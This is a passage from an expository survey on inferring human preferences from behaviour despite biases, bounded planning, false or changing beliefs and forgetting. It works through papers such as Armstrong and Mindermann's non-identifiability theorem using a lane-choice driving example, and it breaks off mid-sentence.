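Suppose the driver knows that the fast lane leads to a junction that always has a queue. The fast lane brings a reward of 10 now and −8 at the next step, while the slow lane brings 6 now and no queue. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fast lane is worth 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8, so the driver should take the slow lane. But a driver who considers only the first step compares 10 with 6 and, at a temperature of 1, takes the fast lane on 98 per cent of trips.

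Random slips can't explain this, because a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the better lane at least half the time at any temperature. An AI that assumes the driver plans ahead must therefore explain the choice another way. If it also assumes that the driver's beliefs are correct, it will infer that the driver doesn't mind queues, and will keep driving into one at a loss of 3.2 per trip. If it is instead given the driver's true dislike of queues, it will infer that the driver doesn't expect one, and will warn them about a queue they already know about.

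*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An AI that instead attributed the lateness to a bias toward immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

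### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an AI can infer if it doesn't know how the person plans. They define a planner as the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and shortcuts. The AI knows the person's policy π and the environment, and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

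Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because one possible planner ignores the rewards and always returns π. This argument applies even if the AI knows what the person believes, unlike the earlier proof that strange enough beliefs can make any policy optimal.

Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem. Whatever policy the AI follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward function.

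Scientists often choose among explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. For a driver who always takes the slow lane, all of these pairs fit:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What an AI with this reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes the slow lane whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything |
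| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the slow lane, 0 for the fast lane | Always take the slow lane |
| Contrary | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the slow lane, 0 for the fast lane | Always take the fast lane |
| Reversed | Applies the driver's real planner to the opposite of the rewards it receives | The driver's real rewards with every sign reversed | Whatever is worst for the driver |

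They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, its Kolmogorov complexity, K. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A program that produces a pair (p, R) needs only a few more lines to apply p to R and output the policy. Therefore K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some small c, and no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to output the indifferent, greedy or contrary pair. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks.
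3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The reversed pair has only two more minus signs than the driver's real planner and rewards, so we can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible pair of planner and rewards is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The pair therefore contains information that the policy does not.

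### What the argument does not show

This last claim is a conjecture, supported by examples but not proved. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest possible program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. The problem of the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the reversed pair would be almost as simple as the sensible pair even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all.

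The theorem doesn't rule out learning people's preferences. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few simple ones will be enough for an AI to learn the rest from data.

The choice of pair wouldn't matter for prediction alone. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that discusses the paper, compares the pairs to two theories of physics that make identical predictions, so no data can change their relative probability. But an AI that acts for the driver has to choose a pair, because it would pick a different lane under the greedy pair than under the contrary one.

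Asking the driver doesn't avoid the problem either. An answer is also an action, so the AI has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth. This is reasonable, but the AI can't establish it from the driver's behaviour.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision could help identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but her call fits both. If she were a program, someone who knew what its variables meant could tell from the code whether she had used the cards or Bob's manner.

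### Assuming particular faults

One approach is to assume specific faults that a person might have. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd for some constant k.

Suppose k is 1, and a walker values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 16. The doughnut shop is 3 steps away, and the café is 2 steps beyond it. At the start, the doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal 16/6 = 2.67, so the walker sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 16/3 = 5.33, so the walker goes in. Ordinary discounting could not produce this reversal, because each step closer would raise both values by the same factor.

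Evans and colleagues distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that their preferences will reverse, from sophisticated people, who do and may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The method uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together with whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

In one test, someone chose the doughnut shop twice and took a detour to the café once. From these choices, the method estimated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, this isn't clear evidence of a majority. The comparison also measures only agreement with human judges, who could be wrong.

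When the researchers didn't say what the walker knew, participants offered other explanations. One explanation for the detour was that the walker was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The method's three most likely kinds of explanation for each route matched the participants'. Even in such a small problem, a systematic fault, a false belief and an ordinary preference can all explain the same walk.

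The method also assumes that the person's real preference is the one without discounting. A walker who is happy with the doughnut might disagree.

### Limits on how far people search

People may also choose badly because the best option is hard to find. In a Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action depends on its value but not on how much thought that value takes to work out. The model therefore can't account for someone who settles for a nearby exit because they can't find the way to a better one.

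Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the amount of search instead. They assume that each person has a budget β, such as the number of moves they look ahead, and average over the possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ_β P(β) π(a | s; R, β).

Computing predictions for several search budgets is practical when the search procedure has a provisional answer at every step, because a single run up to the largest budget also gives the predictions for all the smaller ones.

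Jacob and colleagues first simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. Their method predicted 44 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. It recovered these look-ahead budgets almost perfectly, so they attribute its remaining errors to the rewards it inferred, which were hard to estimate even with the right model of how people searched.

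In chess games between people, the method predicted 44.17 per cent of moves. A rival method that varied how players explore possible moves predicted 43.77 per cent, and imitation without search predicted 42.06 per cent. The gain was small, but the estimated budgets were higher, as one would expect, for stronger players, against stronger opponents, and when players had more time. However, the researchers could assume that everyone wanted to win, so these results don't show whether the method can infer unknown preferences.

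The same person may look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They train several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, then learn which mixture of policies best fits what people do in each state.

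They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's:

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight that varies by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
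| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, although simple imitation still predicted better. Modelling foresight had less effect on the inferred preferences. The rewards from the new method and from standard IRL correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, similar to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't tell from the study which method's estimates are closer.

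The method also may not have measured how far ahead people really looked. In the crossing task, people whose estimated foresight varied more tended to report less anxiety, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for task scores. In the overtaking task, the estimated change in foresight near other cars differed considerably between training runs.

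People can also overlook part of a situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* tries to infer these attentional biases from behaviour. It notes that AI agents trained by playing with copies of themselves, without regard to human biases, do poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks.

### Learning the faults from data

A list of named faults will probably miss some, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using two assumptions to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. Someone who consistently pursued the opposite of their rewards would also satisfy this, so the second assumption is either that the person is close to optimal, or that the AI knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, as in the method of Reddy and colleagues.

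The planner is a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. After training the network, the AI can hold it fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches the person's.

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people on 14-by-14 grids, with 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment. Some of the people were optimal, and others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or had too much or too little confidence in where their moves would take them. Half of them also made random slips. The score is the reward that the AI earned by planning with its inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum:

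| How the AI modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The version in the last row scored low even though it predicted moves better than the version that started near optimal. On new grids, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent. It had learned a planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour well but were useless for helping the person, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

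Learning the planner also lowered the score when people really were optimal, from 98.1 per cent with an exact planning algorithm to about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of adapting to people's faults. They used the neural networks of 2019, so the loss might be smaller now. The task was also easier than modelling the driver, because an AI could score well just by finding the most valuable square, whereas with the driver it has to get the trade-off between time and safety right.

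### When faults reveal preferences

An AI that knows how a person's choices depart from the best ones can sometimes learn more about their rewards than it could if they chose perfectly. *Human irrationality* simulates each kind of departure by changing one part of the Bellman equation. In a driving task, a car had to merge into traffic, and the AI tried to work out which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their rewards, so the AI learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. Their behaviour gave the AI about half the information it needed to identify the reward function.

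The researchers found the same effect in 20 randomly generated MDPs. Of the eight faults they tested, seven could make behaviour more informative than perfect choice if the AI modelled them correctly. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

When the AI wrongly assumed Boltzmann-rational choice, its estimate could be worse than its initial guess. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of fault but the wrong strength. Even when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, it could do better than with the Boltzmann model. An AI may therefore not need an exact model of its partner's faults.

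Some faults make a person's beliefs about the dynamics depend on the rewards. In the study's model of optimism and pessimism, a person multiplies the true probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value) and rescales the results to add up to one. With the rewards of the road example and ω = −0.026, a pessimistic driver believes the chance of an accident is 0.10 when it is really 0.01, because an accident would be so bad.

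This would mislead an AI that tried to use a game to measure the driver's beliefs. If a crash in the game cost 40 points, the same pessimism would give a believed crash probability of only 0.036. If the AI applied this figure to the driver's choices on the road, it would infer an accident cost of about 240 instead of 81.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) has a more encouraging result for single yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. It shows that an observer can more easily identify how someone weighs the two possible mistakes when the right decision is less certain. With enough uncertainty, the observer can identify the person's exact preferences even if that person doesn't decide optimally.

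### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

An AI may not need to know why people fall short of the best action if it knows how far short they fall. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's behaviour loses at most some amount of reward, ε, compared with the best policy, where ε can differ between people. The AI keeps every reward function under which the person stays within that limit. If several people share a reward function, the AI keeps only the reward functions under which all of them stay within their limits.

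In the road example, the fast lane is worth 9.9 − 0.01c at the true accident chance, where c is the accident cost. If the driver always takes the slow lane, which is worth 6, and loses at most ε per trip by doing so, the fast lane is worth at most 6 + ε, so c is at least 390 − 100ε. With ε = 0, the AI would wrongly rule out the mistaken driver's cost of 81. With ε = 3.09, it would keep 81 and every higher cost as possibilities. The limit ε applies whether the loss comes from false beliefs or poor planning.

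The AI can learn much more from several people with different skills than the little it learns in this way from one driver. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the AI can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody acts close to optimally, as long as the group's behaviour covers enough of the problem.

The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and each simulated person knew only one of them. Under the rewards inferred from one person, the best policy fell short by 0.389, but with 20 people the shortfall was only 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treats whatever people do most often as rewarding.

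In a second test, five simulated people each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer to a slightly wrong one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for a model trained with maximum entropy.

A reward function that values everything equally also fits people's choices here, so the method picks a reward function under which people do much better than a policy already known to be bad.

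The method also needs the limits as inputs. If they are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. This is harder with a single human partner, because the AI can't tell from the driver's choices how much reward the driver loses. To set ε for the driver, the AI would already need to know something about their mistakes or about how much reward they would lose in an accident.

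## When beliefs change or the situation is only partly seen

A person's choice can look careless because they couldn't see something the AI could, or had forgotten it. In the decision process described so far, the person sees the full state and has fixed beliefs about its dynamics. Without these simplifications, the AI has to track the person's beliefs as they change from moment to moment.

### Inferring beliefs about a hidden state

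When part of the state is hidden, every new observation changes what the person believes about it. The AI can't estimate each of these beliefs separately, because it may see only one choice per step. Inverse rational control instead assumes that the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts optimally on them, but has the wrong values for some of the task's parameters. Those values, together with what the person has seen, determine the belief at every step, so the AI only has to estimate the values.

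For example, seeing one car skid at night raised the driver's estimate of the chance of ice from 10 to 77 per cent, and a second skid would raise it to 99 per cent. A driver who wrongly believes that cars skid on dry roads 10 per cent of the time, instead of 1 per cent, would reach only 25 per cent after one skid and 50 per cent after two. If the AI left this error out of its model of the driver, it might conclude from the driver's speed that they don't mind skidding.

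Rawat and Rust mention a similar approach in cognitive science, Bayesian theory of mind, which also treats people as planners with partial sight and possibly false beliefs. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, note that earlier work of this kind had learned only the rewards. Their own unknowns, θ, include the transition probabilities that the agent assumes, how reliable it thinks its observations are, and its rewards and costs. The method alternates between two steps:

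1. Using the current guess of θ, calculate how probable each possible sequence of beliefs is, given what the agent saw and did.
2. Change θ so that these beliefs and the recorded actions become more probable on average, and return to step 1.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint. The animal is wrong about how fast the food comes and goes:

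| Chance per step | True value | Animal's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The animal gains 1 for food, loses 0.3 for opening a box, and loses 0.2 for moving between a box and the resting place in the middle. The method recovered values close to the animal's own from 5,000 steps of behaviour. Its estimates of the animal's beliefs about each box at each moment also correlated strongly with the actual beliefs.

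The method still got the rates at which food appears and disappears slightly wrong, but it also overestimated the cost of opening a box, and these errors partly cancelled out. An animal that expects more food but dislikes opening boxes more can behave much like one that expects less food and dislikes opening them less, just as different drivers on the equal-choice curve behave alike. A second simulated animal, given the inferred values, behaved very much like the first. Wu and colleagues present this as support for the method, but similar behaviour can't show that the belief and the cost are each correct. They expect the errors to shrink with more data.

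### Catching fireflies

The 2018 method needs a record of what the animal saw. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon and colleagues drop this requirement, because much of the noise in perception arises inside the nervous system, where no observer can record it. Their method draws 50 possible sequences of observations, works out the beliefs that each would produce, and looks for the θ that maximises the average of

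Σₜ [ log O(oₜ | sₜ; θ) + log π(aₜ | bₜ; θ) ].

The first term measures how likely the observations are if the agent's senses work as θ describes, and the second measures how well the resulting beliefs, bₜ, explain the actions.

The states and actions are continuous, so solving the planning problem again for every guess at θ would take far too long. Instead, Kwon and colleagues train one neural network, once, before the estimation starts. It takes θ as an input and returns the best action for any candidate value.

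The test was a navigation task in which a target, the "firefly", flashes on the ground and vanishes. The player must steer to where it was and stop there. There are no landmarks, so the player has to work out their position from how the texture of the ground seems to flow past. Estimates from 500 attempts by a simulated player, each lasting about 5 to 15 steps, closely matched the player's true parameter values.

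However, the simulated player belonged to the family of models the method searches, so this test couldn't show whether living creatures fit the model. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, said its main weakness was the lack of real data, and some called the paper borderline for that reason.

*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) later applied the method to real behaviour in monkeys, and *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation* (Chen, Noel and colleagues) applied it to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people. The fitted models reproduced the paths of both groups of people, including the more strongly curved paths of the autistic participants. The differences between the groups on any single parameter were small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. A weighted combination of all the parameters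 separated the groups better, with the largest weight on how much turning a person expected from a given joystick movement.

With so many parameters and only 39 people, some separation would appear by chance. But the pattern is plausible, because errors in beliefs and costs can offset each other, which makes a combination easier to estimate than its parts. An AI might therefore learn that its partner steers unusually, but not which belief or cost is responsible.

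### People who forget

Someone who has seen everything relevant can still act on a wrong belief if they have forgotten part of it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of a person looking for a mislaid phone in places that seem to make no sense. In their model, the person plans optimally, but from memories that may have changed.

Let õᵢ and ãᵢ be what the person now remembers of observation i and action i. The belief about the current state is then

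b(sₜ) ∝ Σ p(s₀) O(õ₀ | s₀) Πᵢ O(õᵢ | sᵢ) T(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, ãᵢ₋₁),

where the product runs over steps 1 to t and the sum runs over all possible earlier states.

If a person has a perfect memory, the model can update their previous belief with the newest observation instead of using this long formula, because the previous belief already includes everything they saw before. This shortcut fails when people forget, because the previous belief doesn't show which observations it came from. If the driver who thinks ice is 77 per cent likely forgets the skid, the figure should drop back to 10 per cent, but a driver who reached 77 per cent from a weather forecast would stay there. The model therefore has to recalculate the belief from the whole remembered history at every step.

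The AI knows neither how fast the person forgets nor what they still remember, and the number of possible histories soon becomes too large to check. Zhu and colleagues therefore use nested particle filtering, which keeps a limited set of guesses and gives each a weight. The outer guesses are possible forgetting rates. Each rate has its own set of inner guesses, which are possible versions of what the person now remembers. For each new action, the filter does the following:

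1. It adds the latest observation to every remembered history, then randomly corrupts the history at the forgetting rate it belongs to.
2. It calculates the belief that each history would produce, and how likely someone with that belief would be to take the observed action.
3. It multiplies each history's weight by this probability, and each forgetting rate's weight by the weighted average over its histories.

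The filter gives more weight to forgetting rates whose histories predict the person's actions well, so it estimates the forgetting rate and the current belief together. It runs fast enough for live use because Zhu and colleagues compute the best policy for every candidate rate in advance.

In their test, a user has to look at an object at the bottom of a T-shaped maze and then walk to the arm with the matching object. At every step, the user forgets each remembered sighting with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, one sighting has a 22 per cent chance of lasting three steps, but the chance that at least one of three sightings lasts that long is 52 per cent. Users with this rate learned to look at the object several times before they left. At a rate of 0.7 they went back to check, and at 1 they guessed without looking. An AI that assumed perfect memory might conclude that users with a rate of 0.4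 enjoyed looking at the object and that users with a rate of 1 didn't care about the goal.

The method's average error in estimating the forgetting rate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps and by 95 per cent within 78. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, a rate of 0.6 was also plausible under the filter's estimate for a while, since both rates can lead to the same actions.

All the users were simulated, and they forgot exactly as the filter assumed. The AI also knew the dynamics and what the users wanted. The results show that the filter works when its model is right, but not that it could tell a forgetful person from one with unusual preferences.

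Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could remind the user of what they had seen or suggest a move, which carried a larger penalty. It rarely intervened when the forgetting rate was 0.3 or lower. It reminded moderately forgetful users more often. At rates of 0.9 or more, it relied more on suggesting moves, because these users would forget a reminder almost immediately.

### People who are still learning

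Beliefs about the dynamics can also change. Suppose the driver believes for half a year that the accident chance in the fast lane is 0.10, and then learns that it is 0.01. Their accident cost stays at 81. They take the slow lane on 99.4 per cent of trips in the first half of the year and on 4.4 per cent in the second.

Over the whole year, the driver takes the slow lane on about 52 per cent of trips. If an AI fits one reward function to all these trips and assumes the driver always knew the true chance, it infers an accident cost of about 398. This is just above 390, so the AI would choose the slow lane for someone who now rightly prefers the fast one. If it fitted the two halves of the year separately, it would conclude that the driver's accident cost had fallen from 900 to 81, although only their beliefs had changed.

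Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured this kind of error using simulated learners on a 5-by-5 grid with one hole and two rewarding squares. There were 25 possible reward functions, and the AI initially gave the true one a probability of 4 per cent. When the AI treated the learner as someone who already knew the grid, even 181 attempts barely raised that probability. The earliest attempts were the least useful, because the learner then behaved least like an expert.

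An AI that models how people learn can sometimes find out more about a person's preferences from a learner than from an expert. Suppose someone can press either of two buttons, and each button gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A learner who presses a button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they prefer apples and try the other one if they prefer bananas. On the grid, learners were more informative than experts when both made many random choices, but experts were more informative when their choices were close to optimal.

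The AI didn't need to know exactly how the person learned. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, from 0 to 1, that sets how much learners rely on the rewards they received rather than on their estimates of later rewards. When its true value was 0.5, the AI could assume any value from 0 to 0.8 and still give the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent.

These learners estimated how good each action was and had no explicit T_H, so the method finds their preferences but not their beliefs about the dynamics. The study also supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording their demonstrations. But an AI that helps beginners has to understand them while they are still making mistakes.

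Other methods infer the reward from how a learner improves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of policies, none of which has to be good, and looks for the reward function that explains each change from one to the next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) covers the case where the observer can't see the policies' parameters and has to estimate them from behaviour. Both methods suit artificial learners better than people, because nobody knows the exact rule people use to update their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes weaker assumptions about the learner than an earlier study of robots that assist people, and applies to sequences of decisions, not only repeated one-off choices.

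Tian and colleagues try to learn the update rule itself. They treat the person's beliefs as a hidden state that changes with experience, and train a neural network to predict each change. Without using data on the real beliefs, they train the network to predict beliefs under which the person's recorded actions would be nearly optimal. In simulations, the predicted beliefs became more accurate as the fit to the actions improved.

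The network needs a lot of data, so to model real people, Tian and colleagues combined recordings of 12 participants learning to steer a robot arm. The resulting model describes an average learner and may not fit any particular person. They also warn that if someone has a fault such as short-sightedness, the network will model it as a change in that person's beliefs.

### What people say while they learn

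Actions give only indirect evidence of what someone has learned. A person who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a solution or holding on to a false belief. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to think aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover. The data cover 144 completed games by 64 people.

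The researchers listed each game's rules and compared when a rule first took effect with when the player first showed that they understood it. On average, players took another 90.8 actions to understand a rule. In 4 per cent of cases, they worked it out before it had taken effect. An AI that assumed people learn immediately from everything on the screen would often credit them with knowledge they didn't have yet.

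Players were more often confused than wrong. They accepted a false conclusion about a rule only 15 times, and later corrected 11 of these. In one game, a player thought a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking on its white end was enough. On 79 occasions, players said they didn't understand a rule and had no concrete explanation, and on 57 they hadn't settled on what the goal was.

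In half of the games, players described some rules only roughly. For example, one player said that an enemy followed the player's path but didn't say how far behind. A single T_H describes such a player poorly, because it gives an exact probability for every next state. Until the player knows the goal, the AI also can't assume that the player's actions reflect a fixed preference for any outcome in the game.

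About 47 per cent of the actions pursued a goal, 9 per cent gathered information and 28 per cent did both. An AI that ignored players' desire for information would misread many of these choices. If a player clicked on some purple objects to find out what they were, the AI could conclude that the player liked purple objects.

The recordings probably show better learners than average, since the researchers kept only completed games and each player had first passed a practice game. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled when players understood each rule, and 97 of the 100 labels the researchers checked were correct. A more serious limit is that people don't say everything they think, so they may have understood some rules earlier than they showed, and the count of 15 false conclusions is probably too low. Liu and colleagues counted 593 false conclusions in 119 successful games by language-model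 agents, which write down their reasoning in more detail.

### When the AI's help changes the person's beliefs

An AI that helps someone also changes what that person sees and learns. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, the robot carries out the average of the person's command and its own. From the result, the person may learn something about the robot that is true only while it is helping. An AI can use this effect to teach people on purpose, but it also happens unintentionally.

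Suppose the fast lane of another road has an accident chance of 0.06, which the AI's emergency braking lowers to 0.02. A driver who has always had the braking comes to believe the chance is 0.02 without knowing that the braking is the reason. With an accident cost of 81, they value the fast lane at 8.18 and take it on 90 per cent of trips. If the braking then stops working, the fast lane is worth only 4.54 and the slow lane is better, but the driver still takes the fast lane as often as before. An AI that assumed the driver knew the chance was now 0.06 would infer an accident cost of about 20 instead of 81.

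Help can also stop a person from correcting a mistaken belief. If the AI always steers the driver who believes the fast lane carries a 0.10 chance of an accident into the slow lane, the driver never finds out how safe the fast lane is. They will keep asking for the slow lane, and the AI may take this as further evidence that they dread accidents.

Choices from before and after the AI began to help can therefore come from different human processes, even if the person's preferences stay the same. Tian and colleagues faced this problem in their study because each participant used a robot both with and without teaching. To limit what people carried over from one condition to the other, they gave the two robots different faults, varied the order of the conditions and added a practice round between them.

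An AI in everyday use can't start again with a fresh partner, but it can record which help was active at each choice. It can then fit a separate T_H to each period while keeping R_H fixed across periods. This alone doesn't separate beliefs from preferences, because every period adds unknown beliefs. As with the road that the driver knows well, the AI also needs a period in which it has good reason to know what the person believed, such as years of driving with the emergency braking.

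## How an AI acts on its estimate of the human

After estimating the driver's beliefs and rewards, the AI must still choose how to act on them. It could carry out the driver's choice, pursue the driver's reward function R_H under its own dynamics T_A, or pursue its own reward function R_A.

### Choosing an aim

Suppose the AI uses an accident chance of 0.01 and an accident reward of −81, and knows the driver's rewards. The table gives the average reward per trip, as the driver values it, for two drivers from the equal-choice curve. One has an accident reward of −81 and believes the accident chance is 0.10, and the other has an accident reward of −900 and believes the chance is 0.01. Both choose the slow lane, apart from rare slips. The AI's accident figure is wrong in the last two columns.

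| Aim | Cost 81, true chance 0.01 | Cost 900, true chance 0.01 | Cost 81, true chance 0.10 | Cost 900, true chance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the driver's choice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pursue R_H under T_A | 9.09 | 6 | 0.9 | 6 |
| Pursue R_A under T_A | 9.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −81 |

An AI that carries out the driver's choice never leaves them worse off than they would be alone, and it doesn't need to know the reasons for the choice. Reddy and colleagues' assistance method comes close to this, because it changes which button gets pressed but keeps the outcome the person was trying to reach. But when the AI carries out a mistaken driver's choice, the driver goes on losing 3.09 per trip.

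Pursuing R_H under T_A gives drivers what they would choose if they had the AI's information. This is an improvement only if the AI's information is better. In the third column the driver was right about the road, and the AI's help leaves them worse off by 5.1 per trip. The AI should therefore also consider how likely its own figure is to be right. If it knows that the driver's accident cost is 81, it should take the fast lane only if it is more than 62 per cent sure that the true chance is 0.01 rather than 0.10.

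The case for giving the AI its own reward function, R_A, is strongest when other people are affected. A driver who doesn't mind accidents may injure someone, and an AI with its own reward function could refuse to drive the way that driver would like. Nofshin and colleagues' AI also has its own rewards, with penalties when the person gives up or the AI intervenes, but those rewards serve a goal that the person chose, whereas R_A in the driving example has no connection to the driver's wishes.

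Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, add a safeguard that works with any of these aims. The AI proposes an action, and the person can always override it, though doing so takes some effort. They require that the AI never rule out an option for the person.

### Acting when the AI is unsure which driver it has

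Suppose the AI pursues R_H and the true accident chance is 0.01, but it doesn't know whether the driver is mistaken or fearful. Let q be the probability that the driver is mistaken. The fast lane gains 3.09 per trip for the mistaken driver and loses 5.1 for the fearful one, so it is the better help if

q × 3.09 > (1 − q) × 5.1, or q > 5.1/8.19 ≈ 0.62.

At even odds, the AI should stay in the slow lane. If the driver makes one safe choice in the points game, q rises to about 0.96, and taking the fast lane gains an average of 2.77 per trip. If the driver takes the fast lane in the game instead, q falls to 0.22 and the AI stays in the slow lane. Before the AI knows how the driver will play, the expected gain from a single round is about 1.05 per later trip.

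The threshold is higher if the AI is unsure of its own accident figure. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the true figure is 0.10, and the driver's belief is no evidence either way, q has to exceed 0.85. The main reason is that a fearful driver would lose 87 per trip in the fast lane if the true figure were 0.10.

The calculation also assumes that the driver lets the AI act. Both drivers think the fast lane is 5.1 worse than the slow one, so if taking over the wheel lowers the trip's value by 1, both will still do it. The trip is then worth 5 instead of 6. So an AI that is certain the driver is mistaken can still do harm by heading for the fast lane. It also learns nothing from the override, because either driver would have taken over.

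A compromise may work better. Suppose there is a middle lane where a safe arrival is worth 8 and the accident chance is 0.003, which the mistaken driver believes is 0.03. This driver thinks the lane is worth 5.33, when it is really worth 7.73. Because 5.33 is only 0.67 less than the value of the slow lane, they let the AI take the middle lane. The fearful driver would also let it, and would lose 0.72 per trip. The middle lane is better than the slow one if q is above 0.29, so the AI would choose it at even odds.

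### Multi-view decision processes

Dimitrakakis and colleagues study this kind of steering in general. In a multi-view decision process, the human and the AI differ only in their beliefs, and the AI's are correct. The AI first commits to a policy for the whole task. The human knows this policy and responds with whatever is best according to their own model. The human need not work out this response in advance, and could instead settle into it after getting used to the AI.

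The best possible result is the one the pair would get if the human also had the correct model. The best policy the AI can commit to may do worse than that, and a naive policy, chosen as if the human's model were correct, can do no better than the best commitment. With the three lanes and an override cost of 1, the best possible result is worth 9.09, steering into the middle lane 7.73, and the naive policy 5.

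For rewards between 0 and 1, the naive policy loses at most

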